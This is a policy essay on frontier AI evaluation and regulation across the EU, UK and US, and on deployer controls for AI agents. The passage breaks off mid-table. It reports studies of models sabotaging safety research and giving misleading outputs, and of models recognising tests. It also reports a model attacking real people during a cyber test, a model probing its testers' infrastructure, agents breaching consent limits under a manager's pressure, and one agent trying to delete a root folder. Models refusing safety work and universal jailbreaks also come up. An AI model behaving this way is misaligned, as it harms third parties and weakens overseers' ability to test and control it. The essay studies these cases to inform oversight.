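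A week later his Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that such a law could do little to restrain the companies developing the leading models, because they are in the United States and China. They might also respond by keeping their models out of Britain, he argued, which would leave the country without the technology it needs to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks. His position is compatible with the October clause if ministers see the clause as a reserve power over particular suppliers rather than a test every frontier model must pass.

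The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had argued the opposite. She wanted developers to give independent researchers access to their models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release, and likened this to safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. She compared the institute's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, a ratio of about one to 25,000.

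Some evidence supports Reynolds's worry about access. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But those figures don't measure how compulsory testing would affect access. Britain didn't require testing when developers delayed or withheld those releases, and the EU has many other digital laws that could explain its higher figure.

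The September interruption doesn't settle the matter either. It showed that a voluntary arrangement can fail even when no British law has provoked the companies. But under a British law, Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced a legal duty in London and a request from Washington, and they could have escaped the duty by not selling the new models in Britain. Compulsion works best for a government whose market developers don't want to lose. This is a reason for Britain to act jointly with other countries, as Burnham hopes to do through its G20 presidency in 2027. It is a weaker argument against the October clause, because a company that supplies Britain's power stations already has business there to lose.

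### The United States

Federal testing in the United States is also voluntary. The main testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), signs agreements with developers but has no statutory power to demand a model or stop its release. Butcher also reports that AI companies have signed a self-regulation agreement in Washington, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The events of September show that the federal government may not need a statute to get American companies to do what it wants. But this kind of influence has no published criteria and gives companies no decision to appeal.

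Three states have passed laws on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

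New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold but a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. According to a July 2026 analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

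The American Enterprise Institute regards compulsory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Compulsory transparency also makes developers answerable for safety commitments that many had previously made only voluntarily. But developers still write the frameworks and run the tests, and California's law gives no agency the power to test a model to check whether the published account is true. The Illinois audits should help, but if auditors measure each developer against its own framework, a developer that promises little will pass more easily. The fines are also small by European standards. A company with $10 billion in revenue would lose 0.01 per cent of it to a $1 million fine.

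Other proposals are pending, including a bill in Massachusetts and the FRONTIER Act in Congress. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined another in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposal would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training would go further than the EU's power over sales, because the government could use it before a model was finished.

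David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The objection is that established companies often favour rules that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot. Anthropic would benefit from some such rules, but that does not make outside testing a bad idea. Legislators could reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers, as the state laws partly do, and by letting the government choose the testers.

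The following table compares the existing bodies and laws with the two most developed proposals described here.

| Body, law or proposal | Who may test a model | What it can compel | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The Office, or experts appointed by the Commission | Information, access and corrections, backed by fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Availability of the model in the EU |
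| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, if the developer agrees | Nothing | Nothing |
| UK clause on critical suppliers (October 2026, proposed) | The government, or the developer on its orders | Inspection and testing, backed by sanctions | No general power over releases |
| US federal agreements | Federal testers, if the developer agrees | Nothing | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Published frameworks; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Nothing, but the state can seek penalties |
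| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | The developer | Published frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | No approval of releases, but the state can impose fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | The developer | Published frameworks; incident reports; independent audits from 2028 | No approval of releases |
| Amodei's plan (proposed) | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the laboratories | Risk assessments and access | Risky training |

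### What the mandates leave out

Almost everything in the table applies to developers. Articles 91 to 93 give the AI Office no power to ask the bank for its payment logs or to require a second employee to approve each transfer. The Office can press a developer to reduce h, but it has no power over the formula's other terms.

This means that the Office's strongest power, withdrawing a model, affects safe and risky uses alike. If a model followed planted instructions far more often than its developer had reported, withdrawing it would protect the software firm but would also take the referral tool away from the hospital, where planted instructions pose little danger. A narrower measure, such as withdrawing the model only from agents that read outside text and can send money, would require the Office to know who uses the model and how. It would learn some of this from the developer, and perhaps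 some from companies that build products on the model, through the reporting channel it has opened for them.

The state laws have a similar gap. A deployer in California may report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, as any member of the public may, but SB 53 requires only the developer to do so. If a coding agent damages the software firm's programs and the firm tells no one, the developer may never learn that there was anything to report.

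The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that developers are far too free to pass liability on to deployers, who often have less power and fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. That is true of a hidden tendency in a model, which the hospital cannot discover, but much less true of the decision to let software rank referral letters with nobody reading the lowest-ranked ones. The committee's own principle, that responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent the harm, would make the hospital responsible for that decision.

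### Advising developers and policing them

A government that creates an evaluation authority must also decide whether the same officials should help developers and punish them. The AI Office does both. It organised the drafting of the code of practice and now enforces the rules that the code helps companies meet. Articles 91, 92 and 93 each allow the Office to open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before taking a formal step. This is efficient because a developer may fix a problem in a week that would take a year to litigate, and the officials giving the advice know what the law requires.

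The British experience suggests that a regulator with both testing and enforcement powers might get less cooperation from developers. Developers have shown AISI unreleased models partly because it cannot fine them for what it finds. A company that expected every unfavourable result to be used as evidence against it would involve its lawyers sooner and volunteer less. Officials could also end up reviewing their own work. If testers had recommended a safeguard that later failed, they would be poorly placed to decide whether the developer had been negligent in relying on it.

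An adviser may also be freer than a regulator to give bad news. In November 2026 AISI wrote to the Prime Minister that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". A regulator that had recently accepted AI companies' safety evidence would have found it harder to give that warning.

On the other hand, a regulator without testers would have to rely on others to interpret the results, and there are not enough specialists to staff two large bodies. Testing also carries risks, which someone other than the tester should oversee. The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents took action against real people, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

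It would probably be better for a regulator to make the decisions and the institute to do the testing. The regulator would use its legal powers to obtain models, the institute would test them and report its findings, and the regulator would decide what the developer had to do. Companies could still ask the institute for advice, provided the law made clear which findings it had to pass on to the regulator. Developers would be less candid than with a purely voluntary institute, but the regulator could demand any information they stopped volunteering. The regulator would also need a few technical staff of its own who could notice when the institute had tested for the wrong thing.

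## Which risks model evaluation can govern and what a test result shows

Testers may test for the wrong thing because they chose a poor test, or because a minister asked them something that nobody could learn by examining a model. Central testing suits a risk when four conditions hold:

- The hazard travels with the model into every deployment, so a finding about the model applies to the hospital, the bank and the software firm alike.
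- Testers can find the hazard with tests that they have the time, money and access to run.
- A remedy exists at the model or its release, such as retraining, stronger safeguards, restricted access or delay.
- Duties on deployers would fail, because the person causing the harm would ignore them or because a single failure would be too large.

Without the last condition, an authority could claim jurisdiction over almost any defect in a model. Planted instructions, for example, meet the other three conditions, but the bank's second approver also protects it against them, and the bank has good reason to keep that check. The authority and the bank therefore share responsibility for that risk.

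The table applies the conditions to six other risks. Few of the answers are a plain yes or no.

| Risk | Does it travel with the model? | Can feasible tests find it? | Is there a remedy at the model or its release? | Would duties on deployers fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Yes | Partly; knowledge is easier to test than practical help | Yes, but an imperfect one | Yes |
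| Offensive cyber capability | Yes, though tools add to it | Yes | Partly; defenders need the same skills | Yes, when the deployer is the attacker |
| Tendency to deceive or sabotage | Largely | Partly; it may be rare or hidden | Yes, mainly retraining | Partly |
| Weak safeguards | Yes, if they are in the model or the developer's service | Yes | Yes, except after an open-weight release | Yes |
| Biased hiring | Partly | Mostly in the employer's own process | Partly | No |
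| Leaks of a company's records | Rarely | Only with the company's data and permissions | Rarely | No |

### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

The risk that a model will help someone make biological weapons comes closest to meeting all four conditions. A model's knowledge of pathogens is in its parameters, so the bank acquires that knowledge even if it only uses the model to read invoices. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025 and found that they far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Someone planning an attack will not comply with a duty to keep logs, and governments need to know whether their rules work before the first attack.

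Testing is the weak point, because testers can mark a model's answers to questions but need to know how much further a person would get with the model than without it. To measure this directly, they would have to give volunteers laboratory work on a harmless substitute for a pathogen and let only some of them use the model. Such a trial is slow and expensive, and a newer model may well be on sale before it ends. An authority will therefore often have to act on the results of question-and-answer tests, which are only an indirect measure.

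Cyberattacks are easier to test, because an attack on a practice target either works or it doesn't. On 23 July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) charts success rates on ExploitBench, with 95% confidence intervals. The benchmark tests whether a model given a vulnerability can develop a complete exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to attack the software. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

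The result shows that Kimi K3 can carry out some attacks of this type, and that attackers with access to the best American models would gain little from it. The comparison is therefore useful for judging marginal risk. But if the benchmark supplies the vulnerabilities, the score doesn't measure how well the model finds them. It also doesn't reflect who can get the model. A criminal might prefer a weaker, unmonitored model to a stronger one whose host examines suspicious accounts.

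Training the model to refuse is also a less satisfactory remedy for cyberattacks than for biology. The software firm may want its coding agent to attack the firm's own programs so that it can fix the flaws before somebody else finds them. A model trained to refuse all such work would be unavailable to many defenders who need it for this purpose. Giving security teams access before the public is a better remedy when the developer can do it, and an authority's test results could help decide how long the head start should be.

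### Deception, sabotage and weak safeguards

A model's tendency to deceive or sabotage is harder to test for than a capability, and UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls the existing tests nascent.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory would sabotage safety research. The study used this setting because a model that undermined work there could also undermine the safety of later models. It found no confirmed instance of sabotage across four models. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to engage with safety work, which hinders research but is visible to the laboratory.

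Later tests by UK AISI did find differences between models. Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, and its outputs were significantly more likely to be misleading when checked against its reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. All three models came from Anthropic, and the contrast suggests that the tendency belongs to the model and that changes in training can reduce it. The institute tested only a limited number of scenarios, so the twofold difference may not hold in other work.

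Deployers can reduce the risk of sabotage by limiting which systems an agent can access. Duties on deployers fail when they rely on the agent's own account of what it did, or when a single successful act could do too much damage, as it might if a developer used the model to train its successor. The case for central testing is therefore stronger for an AI laboratory than for a bank that limits the size of each payment.

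Weak safeguards fit the conditions well, because attackers can choose the deployment with the weakest ones. A hospital that protects its own system carefully cannot stop a stranger from misusing the same model elsewhere. In December 2025 the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. But the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.

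That measurement is more useful than a pass-or-fail result, because every system would have failed. But it doesn't show how much effort an attack takes, because once someone has published a universal jailbreak, the next attacker only has to copy it, at least until the developer blocks it.

### Biased hiring and leaked records

A model can carry a bias into every hiring system built on it, and a central tester could look for one by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The harm still depends heavily on how each employer uses the scores. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and women score 2 points lower on average than equally qualified men. One employer interviews only the strongest candidates, with a cut-off that 5% of men pass. About 3.3% of women pass, so a woman has roughly two-thirds of a man's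 chance. Another employer uses the scores only to remove the weakest applications, and 80% of men pass. About 74% of women pass, so a woman has about 92% of a man's chance.

The tester could find the 2 points but not the two-thirds, because only the employer knows where it put the cut-off. Even the 2 points may change when an employer adds its own instructions on what makes a good candidate. The employer also has the records of who applied and whom it interviewed, which are needed to find the problem. It has a legal identity and an address, and it can correct its process after a complaint. A duty on the employer can therefore work, although a rejection still harms the applicant.

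One exception is a tool bought by thousands of employers, which may reject the same people everywhere without any single employer seeing the pattern. Somebody should test such a tool centrally, although an employment or equality regulator is probably better placed to do it than an authority that specialises in models.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same difficulty. Two services use an identical model to answer a question about a drug interaction. One returns the model's first answer, while the other has the model collect the patient's history, medicines and allergies before giving a recommendation. A test of the model alone can't distinguish the two services.

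Leaks of a company's records fit the conditions even less well, because the model usually hasn't received the records before deployment. The deployer decides what the system can read and where it can send things. If the bank's payments agent has no access to personnel files, it can't reveal them, however badly it behaves. Testers can measure some contributing hazards, such as a tendency to obey planted instructions. If the developer had trained the model on customers' records, testers could also check for leaks directly, since the model might reproduce those records for anyone. Otherwise, the useful test is one the company runs on its own system with its own permissions.

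### What a test result proves

When testers find a capability, they have shown that at least one combination of model, instructions and tools has it, and an attacker may be able to copy that combination. The exception is when a model reaches the right result by cheating. UK AISI describes a cyber test that was impossible to solve because its designers had accidentally misconfigured it. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing infrastructure. If it had broken in and copied an answer, a simple scoring program might have credited it with completing the attack set by the test and missed its actual attack on the infrastructure. Somebody therefore has to check what the model did as well as its score.

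When testers don't find a capability, the model may lack it, or the testers may have written poor instructions, left out a useful tool or stopped too soon. A more patient attacker could find a capability that the testers missed.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects to safety cases that rest mainly on a developer's failure to find a problem. It cites a published framework that uses only test evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The paper contrasts this with aircraft engineering. Engineers test an engine, for example by simulating a bird strike, but their confidence also comes from the decisions they made throughout its design, rather than merely from the fact that an aircraft did not crash during testing.

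This is a fair criticism of a developer's case for release. But an authority did not design the model and may have little evidence besides the tests. It can ask the developer for the design evidence, but it also needs to know exactly how much a clean test result shows.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails on a share p of tasks and that testers run it n times without a single failure. If the runs are independent, each has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

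(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 10,000 clean runs the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%, and a model at that bound would fail about 300 times in a million tasks. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish those possibilities. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need three million clean runs. If the true rate were one in a million, 10,000 runs would have only a 1% chance of revealing any failure.

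By the same rule, testers are better placed than deployers to measure h, the rate at which a model acts on planted instructions. The bank in the earlier example receives about 240 invoices a year with planted instructions. If it somehow knew which they were, and none had led to a wrong payment, it could bound the chance that the model obeys an instruction and the bank's checks miss it at 3/240, or 1.25%. The hospital would receive about three such letters in five years and learn almost nothing from them. Testers could write 10,000 hostile invoices and run them in a short time.

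The testers' advantage shrinks if the runs aren't independent. Ten thousand runs might consist of 100 scenarios repeated 100 times each. If failure depends mostly on the scenario, the testers have closer to 100 independent trials, and the bound could be as high as 3%.

The rule also assumes that the test resembles actual use. Suppose that 1% of the 10,000 test runs involve a scanned document, while 10% of the bank's invoices are scans. The testers have seen only 100 scans, all without a failure, so the rule gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate for scans. If the model fails only on scans, it could fail on up to 0.3% of all the bank's invoices, or 3,000 in a million, ten times the figure the rule first gave. If the test included no scans, the rule would give no bound for them, however many runs the testers completed.

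### Four levels of evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a system is aligned, meaning roughly that it behaves as people intend, should say which level of evidence supports the claim. Model-level evidence concerns the effects of training. Response-level evidence concerns single answers to fixed inputs, such as whether they are true. Interaction-level evidence concerns behaviour over a longer exchange, such as whether the system asks for clarification when a request is unclear. Deployment-level evidence concerns a system in use inside an organisation, under that organisation's policies and human oversight.

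Vishwarupe and colleagues write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it (instructions, memory, tools and interface), and C is the context, including the users, the task and the oversight. Testing M alone can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or don't affect it. This is another form of the argument from missing context. The equation doesn't show how much S and C matter in practice, so they ran two studies to find out.

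In one study, researchers examined 16 well-known benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, Chatbot Arena and SafetyBench. Two trained coders from outside the team rated each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of interaction, and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.87). None of the 16 measured whether a system helps its user check an answer, for example by stating its assumptions or giving sources. Only one even partly measured whether users can steer how the system works. Four benchmarks tested longer interactions, but they covered mostly different aspects, so nobody could combine them into one assessment.

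Chatbot Arena received partial credit on four of the eight aspects, while Arena-Hard, which draws its prompts from Chatbot Arena, received it on only one, so the choice of questions did not explain the gap. The rating scheme comes largely from research on how people use computers, and the researchers accept that a different research tradition would have produced a different audit. None of the 16 benchmarks is a dedicated test for dangerous weapons knowledge or hacking. The audit is good evidence against assuming that a model with a high benchmark score will behave well when deployed, but it has little bearing on whether an authority can detect a dangerous capability.

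The other study was an experiment on whether scaffolding changes behaviour. The researchers gave 15 medical, legal and technical prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout under four sets of standing instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. One set made the model a plain chatbot. The other three told it to clarify the request first, to propose a plan and wait for confirmation, or to help the user verify the answer. Coders who didn't know which instructions a model had received rated each transcript, again from 0 to 2.

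The table gives the average scores for helping the user to verify an answer, on the 12 prompts that left out something important.

| Model | Plain chatbot | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Help to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Claude scored the maximum on all 12 prompts when told to help with verification. The same instruction had no measurable effect on GPT-4o, and Llama's highest score came with no special instruction, although the differences between its scores could be due to chance. The experiment used only 12 prompts per condition and no real users, so it can't establish typical effects for other models or other work. It does show that a deployer who copies another company's successful safeguard may get no benefit from it when using a different model.

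Vishwarupe and colleagues also write that evidence at one level gives "only an upper bound" for claims at higher levels. If they mean that a deployed system can't behave better than its model did in a simpler test, Claude's rise from 0.42 to 2.00 contradicts them. A deployer can make a system behave better or worse than the test suggested.

Uncertainty about scaffolding is a bigger problem when the authority tests for tendencies than when it tests for dangerous capabilities. To find a dangerous capability, testers need only one scaffold that brings it out, so they should try many and report the worst result. The importance of a tendency depends on how often it appears in the scaffolds people actually use, and the authority has to either learn what those are from deployers or guess.

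### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that help people oversee AI systems were weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026).

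A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, or behave differently as a result. Anthropic's own measure is closer to what an authority needs. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and counted the transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, which anyone would need to correct the test results.

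A cautious authority could discard every run in which the model showed signs of recognising a test. Out of 10,000 runs without a failure, it would keep 5,700 at Anthropic's rate and 400 at the British rate. The upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to about 0.05% or 0.75%, respectively. Even this correction may be too small, because the remaining runs may also be those that give the model the least incentive to misbehave.

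A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse as well as better. During one of the British institute's cyber tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets people through software they rely on, against real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also attacked in many situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models produced similar results.

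Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. That seems right, particularly since the original targets were real and the model had concluded they weren't. An authority should be slower to accept good behaviour from a model that suspected it was being tested.

### Acting on imperfect tests

Testing can still inform a decision about release despite these problems. Suppose an authority thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. Its test detects the capability 70% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is not. The chance that the capability is present rises to 78% after a positive result and falls to 7% after a negative one.

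Either result should change what the authority does. At 78% it might ask for stronger safeguards before release, while at 7% it might allow the release and ask for continued monitoring. If the possible harm were large enough, 7% would still be too high, and the authority would want a better test. Without the test, the developer would still have to decide whether to release the model, and would base that decision on the 20% estimate.

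Better tests cost more, so the authority also has to decide how much testing it can reasonably demand. EU law requires public measures to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to the tests that the AI Act requires of developers. Several contributors to the article work at the EU's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity, and the article came out of workshops the Office organised.

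Under this approach, a test must be *suitable*, meaning that it gives useful information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful differences between models, measure something relevant to the harm, and follow sound measurement practice. It must also be *necessary*, so an authority can't demand it if a less burdensome test would be at least as informative. Finally, it must be *balanced*, meaning that its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. A small developer can therefore expect lighter demands than a large one when the risk is the same, unless it caused its own difficulties.

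They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. Their example is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three tests, shows the model the section of code where the test's designers have planted a flaw. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions, but testers have to set up several systems to run it. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most.

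The inexpensive test, in which testers show the model where the flaw is, is informative mainly when the model fails. A model that can't exploit a flaw even with this help is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided in a large program. Success shows much less, because a real attacker gets no such help, so a model that succeeds should go on to the harder tests. This is a sensible way to spend a limited testing budget. It also partly answers the worry about weak testing, because a failure is stronger evidence when testers have made the task easier than it would be for an attacker.

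Mougan and colleagues admit that no agreed method exists for comparing how informative two tests are, or for weighing information against burden, so regulators will have to use judgement, which developers will be able to dispute. Using a less burdensome test to decide which models need harder ones is also risky, because a model that recognised the first test and deliberately did badly on it would avoid the harder ones too.

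Starting with a quick check works much less well for tendencies. If a model sabotages one task in a thousand, a check of 100 runs has less than a 10% chance of catching it, and making the task easier doesn't help show whether the model will misbehave. An authority may have to begin with a large and realistic test, or look for evidence elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model that might subvert its controls, and tests that find no subversion support only one of them. The others are that training did not reward subversion, that the model never attempted it during the developer's internal use, and that people would notice if the model reasoned about it. Apollo evaluates models itself and wants outside evaluators to have deep, lasting access to developers, so it is not neutral.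 Some of the relevant records probably exist already. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during both training and internal deployment, and an authority with the power to demand information could ask to see the results.

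## What only the deployer can control

A developer's monitoring records contain nothing about the bank's suppliers, its passwords or the employee who approves its payments, so the bank has to decide what its payments agent may do. The table lists the main controls in the order an organisation would normally set them, with invented settings for the bank.

| Control | Setting for the payments agent | Failure it addresses |
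|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Pay invoices that match an approved order and a delivery record | The agent fills the gaps in a vague instruction in its own way |
| Permissions and data access | Read invoices and orders; pay only suppliers on the approved list | The agent reaches data or money that its task doesn't require |
| Check before an action | Software blocks a payment if the account number differs from the supplier's record | A wrong decision turns into a payment |
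| Human review | An employee approves new account numbers and payments above $10,000 | A case needs knowledge that no rule contains |
| Logging and monitoring | Separate software records every search, refusal and payment | An error continues unnoticed, or nobody can reconstruct it |
| Stopping and recovery | Staff can cancel the agent's access; overnight payments wait until morning | The damage grows while an error continues |

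The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, suggests many of the same measures. Its June 2026 draft of voluntary practices, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, recommends human oversight that suits the risk and autonomy of each use. For agents that make payments, the draft suggests human or dual approval above a set amount and restrictions on direct access to payment systems, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*.

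### Stated purpose

A new bank employee told to "help with supplier payments" would soon learn from colleagues that the bank never pays before delivery. An AI agent has only its instructions and whatever it can look up, so the bank has to write such rules down. A model tester can't do this, because the rules differ between banks and may be known only to the head of accounts. The FSB's draft guidance recommended treating AI as "synthetic employees", but the final version dropped the idea in October, as Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports. The final guidance instead warned that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

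Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested what happens when a firm leaves its rules unwritten. The experiment simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff and 415 synthetic contact records. An agent had to email quarterly performance updates to current clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the main version of the data, only 14 of the 415 people met all three conditions. One set of instructions stated the conditions in a sentence, while the other said only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting. A simulated manager then complained six times that the agent was reaching too few people. The manager said, "I need a serious number by end of day," but never gave permission to relax a condition.

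The agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions stated the limits, and in 13 of 15 when they didn't. If the instructions made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 400 such experiments. The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 for runs with the limits stated, but that figure comes from a milder version of the experiment with three complaints.

Stating the limits also made the breaches smaller. The agent wrote to at most 31 people when it was told the limits and to as many as 220 when it wasn't. Of those 220, 14 were eligible and 131 had no demonstrable consent to marketing. Under Hong Kong law, marketing to people without their consent can lead to three years in prison.

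Four breaches in 15 runs is still far too many for a bank, and the agent came close to more. In all 15 runs with the limits stated, it made at least one search that dropped a condition, although it usually didn't email the extra people it found.

Which condition the agent dropped depended on the firm's records. In the main version, dropping the professional-investor condition raised the number of possible recipients from 14 to 94, and the agent dropped that condition but kept the one on consent. In another version, dropping the professional-investor condition would have raised the number only from 8 to 19, and the agent dropped the consent condition instead in all 15 runs. Dropping consent in the main version would have added even more people, and the agent didn't do it, so Voroshilov's conclusion that legal importance played no part in the choice goes too far. Still, two firms could give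 the same agent the same instructions and find that it broke different rules, and a tester without their records could not predict which ones.

At the bank, the impatient manager is a head of accounts who wants the invoice backlog cleared before the end of the month. A written purpose makes the agent less likely to pay doubtful invoices under that pressure, but the bank also needs controls that work when the agent ignores its instructions.

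### Permissions and data access

Other software enforces an agent's permissions, so they hold even if the agent ignores its instructions. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people at IBM who build agent products. One said that written rules were "not really constraints" because agents can break them. Another described an agent that tried to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer. An instruction might have made this less likely, but an account without permission to delete files would have blocked the deletion.

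The bank can limit what its agent reads, whom it can pay and how much money it can access. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* suggests spending thresholds, approved payees, time limits and a separate account for the agent. With a separate account, the agent can't spend more than the account contains, even if the other limits fail.

Setting these permissions requires knowledge of the bank's own systems. For example, the bank's staff may know that the login they plan to give the agent can also edit the list of approved suppliers. With that login, an agent that obeyed a planted instruction could add the fraudster's account to the list and then pay it. Each permission looks reasonable by itself, but the combination is dangerous. One of the IBM interviewees dealt with a similar problem by making sure an agent never used a confidential sales database together with Google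 Search, which was not approved to receive the data.

Permissions also tend to grow. Every blocked payment makes work for the accounts staff, so they have a reason to ask for wider access. Twelve of the 35 interviewees described a trade-off between reducing risk and keeping the agent useful. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor that responded to the FSB's draft, would set the strictness of controls by the agent's authority, the possible harm and whether anyone can reverse it. By that standard, the bank should give the agent broad permission to read orders but strictly limit its permission to pay.

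### Checks before consequential actions

An agent with permission to pay a supplier can still pay the wrong amount, or pay twice. A check examines each action just before it takes effect. In July 2026 Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published a framework for such checks, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* explains that under SAFR, a bank checks an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before a payment goes through. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* reports that companies have already applied SAFR to agents that make routine payments within fixed mandates. But Davidovic and Tourpe's *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* noted in April 2026 that adoption was still at an early stage, so there is little evidence yet on how well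 these checks work in practice.

To prevent the fraud with the altered account number, the bank can use ordinary software to compare each payment's account number with the one in the supplier's record and block any mismatch before the payment leaves. The bank doesn't need to know how the model works, or whether tiny type, a scanned page or something else fooled it. A tester couldn't build this check without the supplier records.

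Voroshilov tested a check of this kind as one of four added controls. The others repeated the agent's purpose at every turn, restricted its search tool to eligible contacts, and kept a log comparing what the agent was allowed to do with what it did. All the runs in the table used the six complaints. In the first row, the agent had only the vague instructions.

| Controls in place | Runs with a widened search | Emails blocked per run | Runs that reached ineligible people |
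|---|---|---|---|
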